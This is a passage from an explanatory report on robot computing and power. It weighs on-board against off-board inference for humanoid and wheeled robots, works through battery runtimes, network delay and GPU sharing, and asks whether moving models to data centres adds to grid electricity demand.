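# Off-board compute and the power problem for robots: data-centre electricity as a limit on economy-wide automation

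## What is off-board compute, and which power problem is it meant to solve?

Off-board compute is computation that a server does for a robot over a network, in place of a chip inside the robot. Developers use it because the AI models behind general-purpose robots need powerful processors, and a mobile robot has to run its processor on a battery. Servers draw their electricity from grids that in many places are already short of capacity for data centres. The "power problem" of robotics can therefore mean limited battery power or limited grid capacity, and off-board compute reduces the load on the battery but adds to the load on the grid.

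A humanoid robot's battery limits how much computing it can do on board. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a current humanoid's battery at about 2 kilowatt-hours. The robot draws a few hundred watts in normal motion, including 40 to 130 watts for its on-board computer, with peaks of a kilowatt or two. A single Blackwell chip, the Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) that fills many AI data centres, needs liquid cooling and draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, much more than the whole robot uses in normal motion.

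### Watts, watt-hours and gigawatts

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy, in watt-hours, is the total it uses over a stretch of time. An electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts for about three minutes, so one boil uses about 100 watt-hours. A 10-watt lamp uses the same amount of energy in ten hours.

A battery's running time is its stored energy divided by the power the robot draws. At 400 watts, a 2-kilowatt-hour battery lasts five hours. Adding a 1.3-kilowatt GPU on board would raise the draw to 1,700 watts, and the battery would last about 70 minutes. Chiam and colleagues write that a data-centre GPU would "flatten the battery in minutes", which is an exaggeration on their own figures. Their conclusion still holds, because a robot that stops to recharge every hour or so is a poor worker, and it could not carry the cooling equipment anyway.

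Grid planners make the same distinction at a larger scale. Capacity is the power that plants and lines can deliver at one moment, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). Energy is what customers use over a year, in terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours). A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. A region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still lack capacity on a cold evening when demand peaks.

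### Where a robot's computing can happen

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. The choice between on-board and off-board compute is about where to run inference, which continues for as long as the robot works.

The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) distinguishes three places where a robot's computing can run. On-board compute is a module inside the robot. An edge server is a machine on the site where the robots work, typically one workstation-class computer in a factory. The cloud is the processors of a large data centre, which may be in another region. The measurement study *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) used all three: Nvidia Jetson boards (small computers for robots) on board, a modest GPU machine on site with Wi-Fi and a private 5G network, and a larger GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

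Edge servers and the cloud both count as off-board compute, and for the battery it makes little difference which one does the work. For the grid it does matter. An edge server adds to the load on the factory's own electricity connection, whereas a cloud GPU adds to the load of a data centre somewhere else. (Some writers, Chiam and colleagues among them, also use "edge" for the chip inside the robot, so the word needs watching.)

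*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) attributes the small chips in today's robots to strict limits on weight, cost and power. A server isn't bound by the same limits, and several robots can share it. But Pohland and colleagues point out that each robot must send the server a continuous stream of camera images, which can saturate the network.

Companies have not settled on where to run their robots' models. According to Chiam and colleagues, the humanoid maker Figure runs its Helix model entirely inside the robot, while the start-up Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model off the robot on a single GPU. Google DeepMind also offers an on-board model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, for robots that have to work without network delay or an internet connection.

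### Why the models outgrow the robot

Most of these systems use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models at roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. That is far fewer than the trillions in the largest language models, but still a lot for a battery-powered machine. The AEI Team compares OpenVLA, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters, with a lightweight predictor that runs on board in real time and has 7.4 million, nearly a thousand times fewer.

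World action models need more compute to run. They predict video of what will happen next and derive the robot's movements from it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters built at Nvidia. VLAs recognise unfamiliar objects well but often fail at unfamiliar motions. A VLA may recognise a shoelace but be unable to untie it if no robot in its training data did so. The Nvidia team wanted DreamZero to overcome this weakness by learning from video how things move.

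The model needs so much computing power because it makes video by refining random noise in repeated passes, so one movement can take several runs through all 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues had to make inference 38 times faster before DreamZero could produce a new set of movements about seven times a second. Even then, Chiam and colleagues write, it needs two data-centre GPUs, which have on the order of twenty times the computing power of a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's best robot computer. If robot makers come to prefer models of this kind, on-board compute will not be an option for much of the work, whatever happens to batteries.

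### Why planning can move and motor control stays

Many general-purpose robots divide their software into a large, slow planning layer, which interprets the scene and chooses what to do next, and a small, fast action layer, which turns that choice into motor commands. When a robot is told to clear a table, for example, the planning layer identifies the cups and chooses the nearest one, and the action layer closes the fingers and tightens them when the cup begins to slip. A quarter-second delay in planning for the next cup does little harm, but the same delay in correcting the grip would make the robot drop the cup.

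*TWIRL #23* (Carr, 2026), a guide to robot inference, gives target times of 1 to 10 milliseconds for reflexes, 30 to 100 milliseconds for perception, and 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation. The AEI Team puts the average round trip to the cloud at about 100 milliseconds, which is short enough for deliberation but too long for reflexes.

A writer for The Next Web breaks the delay into its parts. In the cloud case:

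delay = capture + encoding + uplink + inference + downlink + decoding

When the model runs on board, the only delays come from capture and inference. A cloud GPU may well finish inference sooner than the robot's own chip would, so the disadvantage of off-board compute comes from the network, mainly because its delay varies. Engineers can design around a constant delay, but an occasional long one leaves the robot without instructions in the middle of a movement. Late responses are also out of date. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) notes that the cloud's response describes the scene as it was when the camera captured it, so the robot may, for example, reach for a cup that someone has since moved.

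Developers cover part of the gap by having the model send a short run of movements at once, called an "action chunk". Google DeepMind's system in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) used these chunks. The large part of the VLA ran in the cloud and returned its output in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot turned that output into movement. The delay from camera to command was about 250 milliseconds, yet the robot received 50 commands a second. At that rate each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so a chunk had to hold at least 13 commands to cover the delay.

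That design also shows that the border between the layers can move. Google DeepMind split the VLA itself, while DreamZero runs entirely off-board, including the generation of movements. In *VLA-ULAP* (2026), the robot consults a cloud VLA only occasionally, and a tiny on-board predictor fills in the movements between calls. Google's newer planning model is more conventional. Developers reach it over the internet and can set it up to call a VLA as a tool, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, one Google model tracked the overall workflow while a VLA moved a humanoid's arms and hands, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

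Chiam and colleagues expect robots that use off-board compute to keep fast motor control and safety functions on board, along with simple fallback routines for when the connection drops. They estimate that the remaining board, which handles perception and the wireless link, would use 20 to 30 watts.

### The battery constraint and the grid constraint

The battery constraint is the limit that stored energy and the ability to shed heat place on a robot's work. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, describe energy, computing and heat on a humanoid as a trilemma. A stronger chip drains the battery faster and needs more cooling, and a larger battery or cooler adds weight that the motors must move. A humanoid also uses energy to keep its balance, even when idle. Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, adds that, unlike an electric car's battery, the pack must fit inside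 a torso, supply sharp bursts of power to dozens of joint motors while running the computer, and still last a working shift.

The battery constraint applies to each robot separately, so it does not get worse as a fleet grows, and owners can work around it with charging breaks or spare packs. It does not affect welding arms and other fixed robots, which make up most of today's industrial stock, because they run on mains power.

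The grid constraint is the limit on how much electricity plants and lines can deliver to a place, and how soon. It applies to the total load. One robot's charging is too small to notice, but each additional robot adds to the total, as do the servers that compute for it. A spare battery pack does not ease this constraint. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, describes megawatts, cooling and grid reliability as limits on data centres alongside the supply of chips. It quotes the energy analyst Jon Gordon, who sees the real problem as "the inability to get generation online fast enough".

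Off-board compute links the two constraints through a quantity worth defining exactly. Data-centre power per robot is the server power, with cooling and other overhead, that one working robot needs off-board:

data-centre power per robot = server power × PUE ÷ number of robots that share the server

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overhead add a fifth to the computers' use. If, for illustration, five robots shared a 1.3-kilowatt GPU at that PUE, each would account for about 310 watts, before counting the rest of the server. That is in the same range as what a robot itself draws while moving. The load is also steady, whereas a chatbot's comes in bursts. Chiam and colleagues describe robot inference as a closed loop with a moving world, in which the model takes in a new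 image and outputs a short chunk of movement several times a second.

### The claim

The claim examined here is that off-board compute eases the battery constraint on each robot but moves load to the grid, where it adds to the electricity constraint on all robots together.

Offloading may use far more electricity in the data centre than it saves on the robot, because it also lets the developer switch to a model that no on-board chip could run. Without offloading, a humanoid would realistically carry a Jetson of 40 to 130 watts, not a Blackwell GPU, and run a model small enough to fit it. Offloading replaces the Jetson with a 20-to-30-watt board, which saves the battery some tens of watts. How much of the server's electricity use to attribute to offloading, and how much to the robot's greater capability, is partly a matter of bookkeeping, but the grid has to supply it either way.

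Two statements that seem to contradict each other are compatible because they concern different power constraints. Chiam and colleagues write that "Offloading sidesteps the power constraint." This is right about the robot's body, and the sentence ends a passage about the 2-kilowatt-hour battery and the heat of a GPU. Robert Liew, a research director at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, is talking about electricity supply when he says that "Power constraints are becoming a real brake on robotic adoption". His firm's forecast counts what robots draw from the grid, on top of the demand from AI data centres, and leaves out the data centres that train robot models to avoid counting them twice. Off-board inference does not ease the supply constraint, and makes it worse if it adds new servers. The firm's announcement supports Liew's remark with a forecast of rising demand, but gives no example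 of a buyer who postponed robots for want of electricity.

Judging the claim requires several further facts. One is the share of a robot's power that goes to computing, since a robot that uses most of its power for motors gains little from a smaller chip. Another is whether a shared server uses less electricity than many small chips for the same work once cooling and the network are included. The effect on the grid depends on how many robots work at once and how much data-centre power each needs, which better chips could reduce and more ambitious models could increase. It also matters how long a utility takes to supply a new data centre, and whether more expensive electricity would deter people from buying robots. Finally, a shortage of electricity slows automation only if electricity is the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would not speed automation up. Chiam and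 colleagues already name a rival candidate, memory chips, which robots and data centres both need.

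## How much power does off-board compute save on the robot itself?

Off-board compute can more than double the running time of a light wheeled robot. It adds only roughly an hour to a full-size humanoid that runs for five, because the humanoid's computer uses a smaller share of its power.

### Where a robot's power goes

A robot's battery powers the motors and their drive electronics, the sensors, the computer and the radio. Few researchers meter all of these separately. More often they measure the whole robot's power draw at the battery during different activities, which still shows how much power movement uses.

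*X2-N* (2026) measures the power that a humanoid robot draws when standing, walking and rolling on wheels built into its ankles. The robot is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 31 kilograms. Standing still, it drew 74 watts. Its joints produced less than half a watt of mechanical power, so almost all of the 74 watts went to the on-board computer, the communication modules, the drive electronics and the current that motors need to hold a pose. Walking raised the draw to 133 watts at 0.4 metres per second and 173 watts at 1 metre per second, with short peaks, one of them above 1,000 watts. Rolling with straight knees took 94 to 111 watts over the same speeds.

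The humanoid in *Stay Seated* (2026) drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting on a chair with castors, so holding its body up was probably not its main use of power while standing. The comparison comes from a single one-minute trial in each posture.

The best figures for a robot that stands and works with its hands are in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026). The robot tested, a widely used Chinese humanoid called the Unitree G1, drew 135 watts standing at rest. Moving its left arm in 897 different ways, from single joints to the whole arm, changed the draw by between minus 5 and plus 27 watts. The draw fell when the arm ended in a pose that took less effort to hold than the starting one. The most demanding movement therefore added only a fifth to the power used for standing. Lifting a heavy box would take more.

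Cameras and radios use little by comparison. The computer and camera on *ToddlerBot* (2025), a small open-source humanoid, together use about 15 watts, while the motors use an estimated 60 watts when it walks. In *Intra-DP* (2025), a robot's Wi-Fi card drew 0.21 watts while transmitting.

### When the computer is a large share

*Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (Gupta, 2025) reviewed 79 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Motors were the main energy consumer in 68.4% of them and computing in 13.9%. Most of these studies predate robots that run models with billions of parameters, and about half tested their ideas only in simulation, so the review probably understates the computer's share today.

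Legged robots that walk a lot fit the older pattern. A robot with an arm in *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) used 175 watts on standby, with all its computers and motors switched on, and another 403 watts to walk between measuring points. An earlier walking controller needed 475 watts for the same trip, so better walking software saved 72 watts, as much as many humanoids could save by moving their AI models to a server.

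The computer uses most of the power when a robot moves little, rolls on wheels, or carries a lot of computing for its size. The cargo vehicle in *LEVA* (2025), which has wheels on legs, drew 200 watts while idle, mainly because its two PCs kept a lot of computing capacity available.

*Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Liu, Shi and Shin, 2025) breaks down the power use of a small wheeled robot that drew between 30 and 90 watts in total. The motors' share ranged from 16.6% to 54.6%. Running navigation and object detection added 30 watts. When the robot steered itself, and so spent part of its time stationary, the motors' share fell to the bottom of that range, while the GPU alone used more than 37%. The computer kept processing camera images at full rate while the robot stood still and nothing in view changed.

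The three researchers lowered this waste without a server by writing software that slows the on-board computer when the scene is changing little and no collision is near. Running object detection three times a second instead of six cut the power of the computer and sensors from 36.5 to 26.8 watts. The full software system reduced the robot's total draw by 38.1%. Estimates of what offloading saves should therefore use a well-managed on-board computer as the baseline, but published estimates often don't.

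### The condition for offloading to save energy

Engineers worked out when offloading pays for the battery around 2010, for mobile phones and handheld computers. Offloading saves the device energy if:

power while computing × time to compute locally > (power while sending × time to send) + (power while waiting × time the server takes)

The left side is the energy the device would use to do the job itself. The time there depends on the number of instructions in the job and the speed of the device's chip. The first term on the right is the energy the radio uses, and its time is the amount of data divided by the network's bandwidth. The last term is the energy the device uses while it waits for an answer. Miettinen and Nurminen, at Nokia's research centre, stated the same condition in *Energy efficiency of mobile clients in cloud computing*: the savings have to exceed the energy used for the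 extra communication. This was a demanding condition for phones because a phone's radio could draw more power than its processor.

*RRTO* (2025) reports the power draw, excluding motors, of a four-wheeled robot with a Jetson Xavier NX, a small and older Nvidia board. The robot drew 13.35 watts while running a model, 4.25 watts while communicating with a server and 4.04 watts on standby.

Suppose a model takes half a second to run on this board, which uses 6.7 joules (a joule is one watt for one second). If sending the image takes 0.05 seconds and the server needs another 0.05, the right-hand side comes to 0.4 joules, a sixteenth as much. This overstates the saving a little, because the board still draws standby power after the answer arrives. Including that power for the rest of the half-second brings the total to about 2 joules, a saving of 70%.

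On these numbers, offloading would use more battery energy than computing on board only if sending took more than three times as long as computing. Delay would make the robot useless well before that point. So for a robot running a large model, the old condition for saving energy is nearly always met, and delay decides whether offloading is practical.

For the waiting term, *Intra-DP* puts a robot's idle draw at 95% of its active power. This matches the ratio of standby to communicating power in *RRTO*, 4.04 to 4.25 watts, so it need not conflict with the 13.35 watts. The 0.21-watt difference is exactly the Wi-Fi card's draw. Almost all the energy a robot spends on offloading goes to keeping its own board switched on. The largest saving therefore comes from replacing the board with a smaller one, which the formula does not cover because it assumes the same device on both sides.

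In the *Intra-DP* tests, the robot used the least energy when it sent all the computation to a server and the most when it ran everything on board. A method that split each model between the robot and the server used at most 20% more of the robot's energy than sending everything.

The condition includes the server's speed but not its energy use, so meeting it doesn't mean that total electricity use falls. A wasteful server meets it as easily as an efficient one if both answer equally fast. Leaving out the server's energy made sense for a phone user who cared about the battery, and the practice has persisted. *Agentic AI for Low-Altitude Semantic Wireless Networks* (2025), which models whether to generate a robot's commands at a base station or in the cloud, leaves out the cloud server's energy on the grounds that the server has a constant power supply.

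### The "Offload or Overload" measurements

Pohland and colleagues compared on-board, edge and cloud computing for current AI models using three robots. Stretch 3 is a $25,000 wheeled robot with a gripper and 216 watt-hours of battery capacity, meant for homes and workplaces. TurtleBot 4 costs $2,000, has a 26-watt-hour battery and can drive but not pick things up. The third was a pair of SO-101 arms, which cost about $300 each and were fixed in place and used with three cameras.

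Their Jetson boards were the Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, the Orin AGX with 32 and the Thor with 128. On site they used a server with an L4, a small data-centre GPU, and a DGX Spark workstation. The cloud machine had an A100, a data-centre GPU some generations older than the Blackwell. They ran five workloads, most of them twenty times on each chip.

| Workload | Task | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
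| VLMaps | Update a labelled 3D map while driving | TurtleBot 4 | 59% slower on the Thor than on the A100; 383% slower on the Orin AGX |
| GraphEQA | Find out whether the lab door is open | Stretch 3 | 312 seconds on the A100, 360 on the Thor, 511 on the Orin AGX |
| RTAB-Map and nvblox | Turn a corner and avoid a hidden obstacle | TurtleBot 4 | 100% success on every chip except the Orin Nano, which reached 70% |
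| π0.5 | Pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and box it | SO-101 arms | 80% success on the A100 and the Thor, 30% on the Orin AGX |
| DreamZero | Grab a frying pan | Simulation with video recordings | 6.2 seconds per inference on the A100, 19.3 on the Thor |

Memory was the first obstacle. The models other than DreamZero, together with the operating system, need about 50 gigabytes, which rules out the Nano and the Orin AGX. DreamZero alone needs more than 120 gigabytes.

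The gap between 80% and 30% in the tape task comes from delay. π0.5, a VLA made by Physical Intelligence, computes each action chunk while the arms carry out the one before. This took about 60 milliseconds on the A100, 144 on the Thor and 440 on the Orin AGX. On the Orin AGX, the arms ran out of instructions before new ones arrived, so they stopped and started, and the jerks made them drop or miss the tape. Each chip had twenty attempts, so the gap is 16 successes against 6, which is too large to be explained by chance.

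The Thor matched the A100 on this task. A robot can therefore run a VLA of this size on a good on-board chip without losing skill, and offloading mainly saves battery. DreamZero is different because even the A100 was far too slow for it.

#### The battery estimate

The researchers plugged each Jetson board into a smart plug, a wall socket adapter that reports power consumption over the network, and averaged the readings over each task, including the moments when the chip was idle. A smart plug measures everything the board draws from the socket, including losses in its power adapter. The tests in *LoopQ* (2026) instead read monitors inside the Thor every 10 milliseconds, one for the GPU and one for the whole module. Because these methods measure different parts of the system, power figures for "a Thor" from different papers aren't directly comparable.

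The mapping workload drew the most power, followed by π0.5. The Thor did the work much faster than the Orin AGX and used only slightly more power, so a robot maker saves little power by choosing the Orin.

Pohland and colleagues then estimated the effect on Stretch 3, whose sensors and motors use about 30 watts. They assumed that all computing moved off the robot except for a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, which passes on data and uses about 6 watts. At a total of 36 watts, 216 watt-hours last six hours. By their estimate, an on-board Thor raises power use by up to 160%. At 160%, Stretch 3 would use about 94 watts, including some 64 for the Thor, and run for 2.3 hours.

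This estimate is close to the best case because its base load of 30 watts is less than half what the *X2-N* robot needs just to stand, and because its Raspberry Pi only passes on data, leaving collision avoidance to the server. In the study, ordinary network delay cut the success rate at avoiding the obstacle from 100% to 80%. Collision avoidance is therefore better kept on board, which requires a stronger chip than a Raspberry Pi.

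#### What the network costs

In the network tests, π0.5 ran on the DGX Spark and succeeded 80% of the time over a near-perfect connection. Success fell to 70% with an added delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way and varied by about 15. If this test also had twenty attempts, the drop amounts to two extra failures and could be chance. But the fall in obstacle avoidance also suggests that delay hurts performance. Moving π0.5 to the faster A100 brought success back to 80%, so a faster server can make up for a slower network.

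Video is the larger problem. Three cameras sending uncompressed-quality images for the tape task needed about 100 megabits per second, so a few tens of robots would fill a network. Ordinary video compression cut this to 12 or 6.5 megabits but lowered the success rate, with the worst reported losses from compression at nearly 20%. In mapping, the robot recognised 59 objects at full quality, but missed 29% of them when it sent one image per second instead of fifteen.

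Robots sharing a Wi-Fi network also delay each other's traffic. When other robots were each sending 50 megabits per second, the average round-trip time for a robot sending nothing else rose to about 25 milliseconds and varied much more, even though the researchers had tuned the network for low delay and shielded it from interference.

#### Sharing one GPU

A GPU running a robot model is idle much of the time, because the arms take longer to carry out a movement than the GPU takes to compute it. One GPU can therefore serve several robots and process their requests in batches.

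For π0.5, the A100 processed one request in 63 milliseconds and a batch of four in 158, compared with about 250 for four requests in a row. A robot with its own Thor waits 144 milliseconds, so four robots sharing an A100 wait about 10% longer. For Qwen 2.5, the language model that does the planning in GraphEQA, the A100 processed a batch of four 18% faster than a Thor processed a single request.

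The pure vision models gain almost nothing from batching. SAM, which outlines objects in an image, took 0.37 seconds for one request and 1.45 seconds for four. The A100 was only 13% faster than the Thor on a single request, so four robots sharing an A100 would wait much longer than if each had its own Thor. The ratio of one A100 to four robots therefore holds for the models that plan and act, but not if the robots also send their mapping to the server.

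Running different workloads on one GPU also takes care. When π0.5 and the mapping workload shared the A100 under its default settings, π0.5 became 75% slower. Capping the mapping at a tenth of the GPU cut that slowdown to 3%, but mapping each image took more than three times as long. This is usually a good trade, since a robot can use a map that is a few seconds old but has to adjust its grip faster than that.

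### What the saving is worth on a humanoid

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* cites earlier work in which running the model on board shortened a robot's battery life by up to 45%. A loss that large means the computer adds about 80% to the robot's other power draw, which is plausible for a light wheeled robot and for some small humanoids. If the humanoid in *Stay Seated* had to run a 64-watt Thor in addition to its existing electronics, its 421-watt-hour battery would last 2.4 hours of standing instead of 3.8, a loss of about a third.

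A full-size humanoid has a larger battery and larger motors. The table uses the 2-kilowatt-hour battery and the figures for the on-board computer and the remaining board from Chiam and colleagues, with an assumed total draw of 400 watts. Each running time is the battery capacity divided by the power draw.

| Robot | Computer on board | Board after offloading | Running time before | Running time after |
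|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 3, data relay only | 64 W | 6 W | 2.3 h | 6.0 h |
| Stretch 3, perception and safety kept on board | 64 W | 25 W | 2.3 h | 3.9 h |
| Humanoid, smallest saving | 40 W | 30 W | 5.0 h | 5.1 h |
| Humanoid, middle of the range | 85 W | 25 W | 5.0 h | 5.9 h |
| Humanoid, largest saving | 130 W | 20 W | 5.0 h | 6.9 h |

The saving depends heavily on how much power the remaining on-board computer draws, which depends on how much of the robot's software the developer is willing to run over the network. On Stretch 3, using a 25-watt board instead of the 6-watt one cuts the saving by more than half.

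### What offloading leaves untouched

Offloading computation does not reduce the power a robot's motors draw from the battery or the heat they produce. According to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), some multi-purpose robots run for only one to two hours on a charge, which makes them harder to justify against a human worker. Lifting heavy objects takes bursts of power that today's batteries supply poorly, and it causes overheating.

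The IEA estimates that batteries would need to store about twice as much energy per kilogram for robots to work a full human shift, which would take around ten years at today's rate of improvement. The IEA assumes an eight-hour shift, a present density of 110 watt-hours per kilogram and no gain in the robots' own efficiency. It also uses an average running time. Doubling the energy density gets a robot through eight hours only if it already lasts four, so robots that last one or two hours would need a much larger increase.

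The estimate excludes efficiency gains such as offloading, so the two can be compared. Doubling in ten years is growth of about 7% a year. In the table's middle case, offloading lengthens a humanoid's running time by 18%, which equals a little over two years of battery progress. To match the full ten years, offloading would have to double the running time, so the computer would have to use half of the robot's total power.

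Charging breaks shrink the gain further. Flaherty's *Structural battery boost for humanoid robot* reports that Figure's third-generation humanoid has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts five hours at peak performance and charges at 2 kilowatts. A full charge takes at least 70 minutes, so the robot can work about 81% of the time. Cutting its power draw by 60 watts would raise that to 83%.

Swapping batteries would help much more, since the robot stops only for the exchange. The IEA calls this feasible but practical only in some settings. The owner has to buy extra packs, and the designer has to arrange the cells so that the pack comes out easily, which limits the choice of battery technology. Figure has made the battery's casing part of the robot's structure to save weight, which makes a quick swap difficult.

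Fitting a bigger battery pack increases the energy that a fire could release. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes how its engineers heated a cell until it went into thermal runaway, to check that no flame escaped from the pack. They also worked with a testing laboratory to develop a safety standard, because none existed for humanoid batteries.

### Why developers choose differently

Battery savings of this size do not determine where a robot maker should run its models. Figure and Physical Intelligence both work on general-purpose robots, but Figure computes on board while Physical Intelligence uses an off-board H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU), so the choice does not depend only on how hard the job is.

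An on-board model suits a robot that has to work anywhere, and it keeps working when the wireless signal drops between access points. But the maker has to put a chip in every unit and use a model that fits it. Chiam and colleagues expect smaller companies such as Dyna and Sunday to start with on-board models, because their first robots work in narrow, controlled settings where a modest model is enough.

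Running the model off board can make the robot respond faster, even with the network delay. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* reports delays up to three times shorter with a server GPU over Wi-Fi than with a 70-watt Thor on the robot, even for lightweight models. Off-board compute also lets a company that is still changing its model every few months avoid redesigning the robot's electronics each time the model grows.

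Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia and Google DeepMind to favour the cloud for the heavy models. They think the smaller companies will later move to whichever mix of on-board and off-board compute performs best for its cost.

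## Does moving computation to a data centre reduce the total electricity used?

Moving computation to a data centre reduces total electricity use only if enough robots share each server. Running a small vision-language-action (VLA) model on a well-run server uses slightly less electricity than putting a chip in every robot. Running a world action model in a data centre uses far more, mainly because each robot then gets more computing power than it could carry on board.

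### The two sides of the account

The motors, sensors and drive electronics use the same power wherever the model runs, so they cancel out. What remains, measured at the grid, is:

on-board power per robot = c ÷ η

off-board power per robot = r ÷ η + n + (S × PUE ÷ N)

- c is the power the on-board AI computer draws, in watts.
- r is the power of the smaller board that stays on the robot after offloading, for perception and the radio.
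- η (eta) is the charging efficiency, the share of grid electricity that gets through the charger and battery to the electronics.
- n is the power the network uses to carry one robot's data.
- S is the power of the server.
- PUE is the data centre's power usage effectiveness, which adds cooling and other overhead.
- N is the number of robots that share the server.

Only the battery loads are divided by η, because the server and the network run on mains power. The bracketed term is the data-centre power per robot.

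Offloading breaks even when the two sides are equal, which gives:

break-even N = S × PUE ÷ ((c − r) ÷ η − n)

The numerator is the power the data centre draws to run one server. The denominator is the power each robot saves, minus the power used by its network traffic. If that net saving is zero or negative, moving computation to the data centre doesn't reduce total electricity use, however many robots share the server.

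The formula assumes that the robot works equally fast whether its computation runs on board or in a data centre, but it may not. In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints*, Zhang, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the servers behind several hundred parcel-handling and other robots run by X Square Robot. When they added 200 milliseconds of delay before each set of movements reached the robot, it handled 29.6% fewer parcels. If its total power draw, including its motors, stayed the same, it would use 42% more electricity per parcel. That increase would cancel any electricity saved on chips.

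### Seven robots on one GPU

Chiam and colleagues ran the world action model DreamZero on one B300, a recent data-centre GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and added robots until responses arrived too late. Each response contains a robot's next 1.6 seconds of movement, so a robot that waits longer than that stops mid-motion. The GPU could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot missed one.

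The GPU served the robots one after another. Batching their requests would not have helped, because DreamZero processes thousands of pieces of video at once. A single request already fills the GPU's arithmetic units, so two requests take twice as long as one.

The result depends on generous assumptions. The GPU is on site, with a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, and the software uses 4-bit numbers and reuses earlier results. The model also refines its video in one pass instead of the usual four, and Chiam and colleagues did not check how well a robot would perform with this change.

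The model might perform badly with a single pass. When Ye and colleagues tried one on a table-clearing task, progress on the task fell from 83% to 52%. Retraining the model for single-pass use raised progress to 74%, but the B300 test did not include that retraining. *Flash-WAM* (2026) reports a similar drop for another world action model on a Unitree G1 humanoid. With a single pass for the video and no retraining, the robot succeeded in 40% of attempts when the movements got two passes and in 23% when they got one. *Motubrain* (2026), however, reports speed-ups that changed success rates by less than one percentage point, for a world action model that runs 11 times a second on a single cloud GPU.

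If seven robots share a data-centre GPU that draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, each robot accounts for 170 to 200 watts before any overhead, compared with 40 to 130 watts for an on-board Thor.

Suppose that a GPU serving seven robots draws 1.4 kilowatts, the PUE is 1.2, charging is 90% efficient, the board remaining on each robot draws 25 watts and the Thor draws 130. Leaving out the network for now, the data centre draws 1,680 watts for the GPU, or 240 watts per robot. The remaining board adds 28 watts from the grid, for a total of 268 watts per robot, compared with 144 watts for the Thor. Offloading therefore uses nearly twice as much electricity in this case.

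Removing the Thor saves (130 − 25) ÷ 0.9 = 117 watts per robot. The break-even is therefore 15 robots per GPU, since 1,680 ÷ 117 = 14.4. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even robots per GPU |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| GPU draws 1.2 kW | 13 |
| PUE of 1.5, as in a poorly cooled server room | 18 |
| Another 400 W per GPU for the rest of the server | 19 |
| Network uses 20 W per robot | 18 |
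| Charging only 80% efficient | 13 |
| Thor draws 64 W | 39 |
| Thor draws 40 W | 101 |

The Thor's power draw matters far more than anything else in the table. The 130 watts in the example is its rated maximum, and it uses much less when the robot calls its model only occasionally. The 64 watts is the average implied by Pohland and colleagues' battery estimate.

More efficient on-board chips would raise the break-even number of robots further. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) lowered a robot chip's operating voltage and designed the hardware and the model to tolerate the resulting errors. In simulation, this cut the chip's energy use by 29.5% to 37.3%. The same cut on a 130-watt Thor would raise the break-even from 15 robots to between 23 and 27.

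Offloading needs more robots per GPU to save electricity than to save chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that it uses less advanced silicon than on-board chips above about seven robots per GPU, and less memory above about five. At ten robots per GPU, a fleet would save scarce chips but use more electricity than it would with on-board computing.

### Why the seven-robot comparison is not like for like

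The Thor is far too slow for DreamZero, so it would have to run a less capable model, and the two chips would be doing different jobs.

Most of the extra electricity goes to extra computing. Chiam and colleagues put the B300 at about 14 times the computing power of a Thor. It draws about 11 times as much electrical power, so it does roughly 30% more arithmetic per watt. This advantage is small because both chips belong to the same generation, and cooling and the rest of the server use it up. When seven robots share one B300, each gets two Thors' worth of computing and uses about twice one Thor's electricity.

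The Thor may eventually be able to do this work. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates that it could in theory run DreamZero 10 to 19 times a second with 4-bit numbers. This upper limit assumes that the chip's memory and arithmetic units run at full rated speed, and real software is far slower. Lighter world action models already get closer to real time. A fast version of *DiffWAM* (2026), which steers drones, takes 1.08 seconds per inference on a Thor.

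### The same model on the robot and on a server

A fair comparison needs a model that both machines can run well, such as a VLA of 2 to 4 billion parameters. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reports that the VLA π0 runs at 19 inferences a second on a Thor. A robot needs a new output from π0 only about twice a second, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*.

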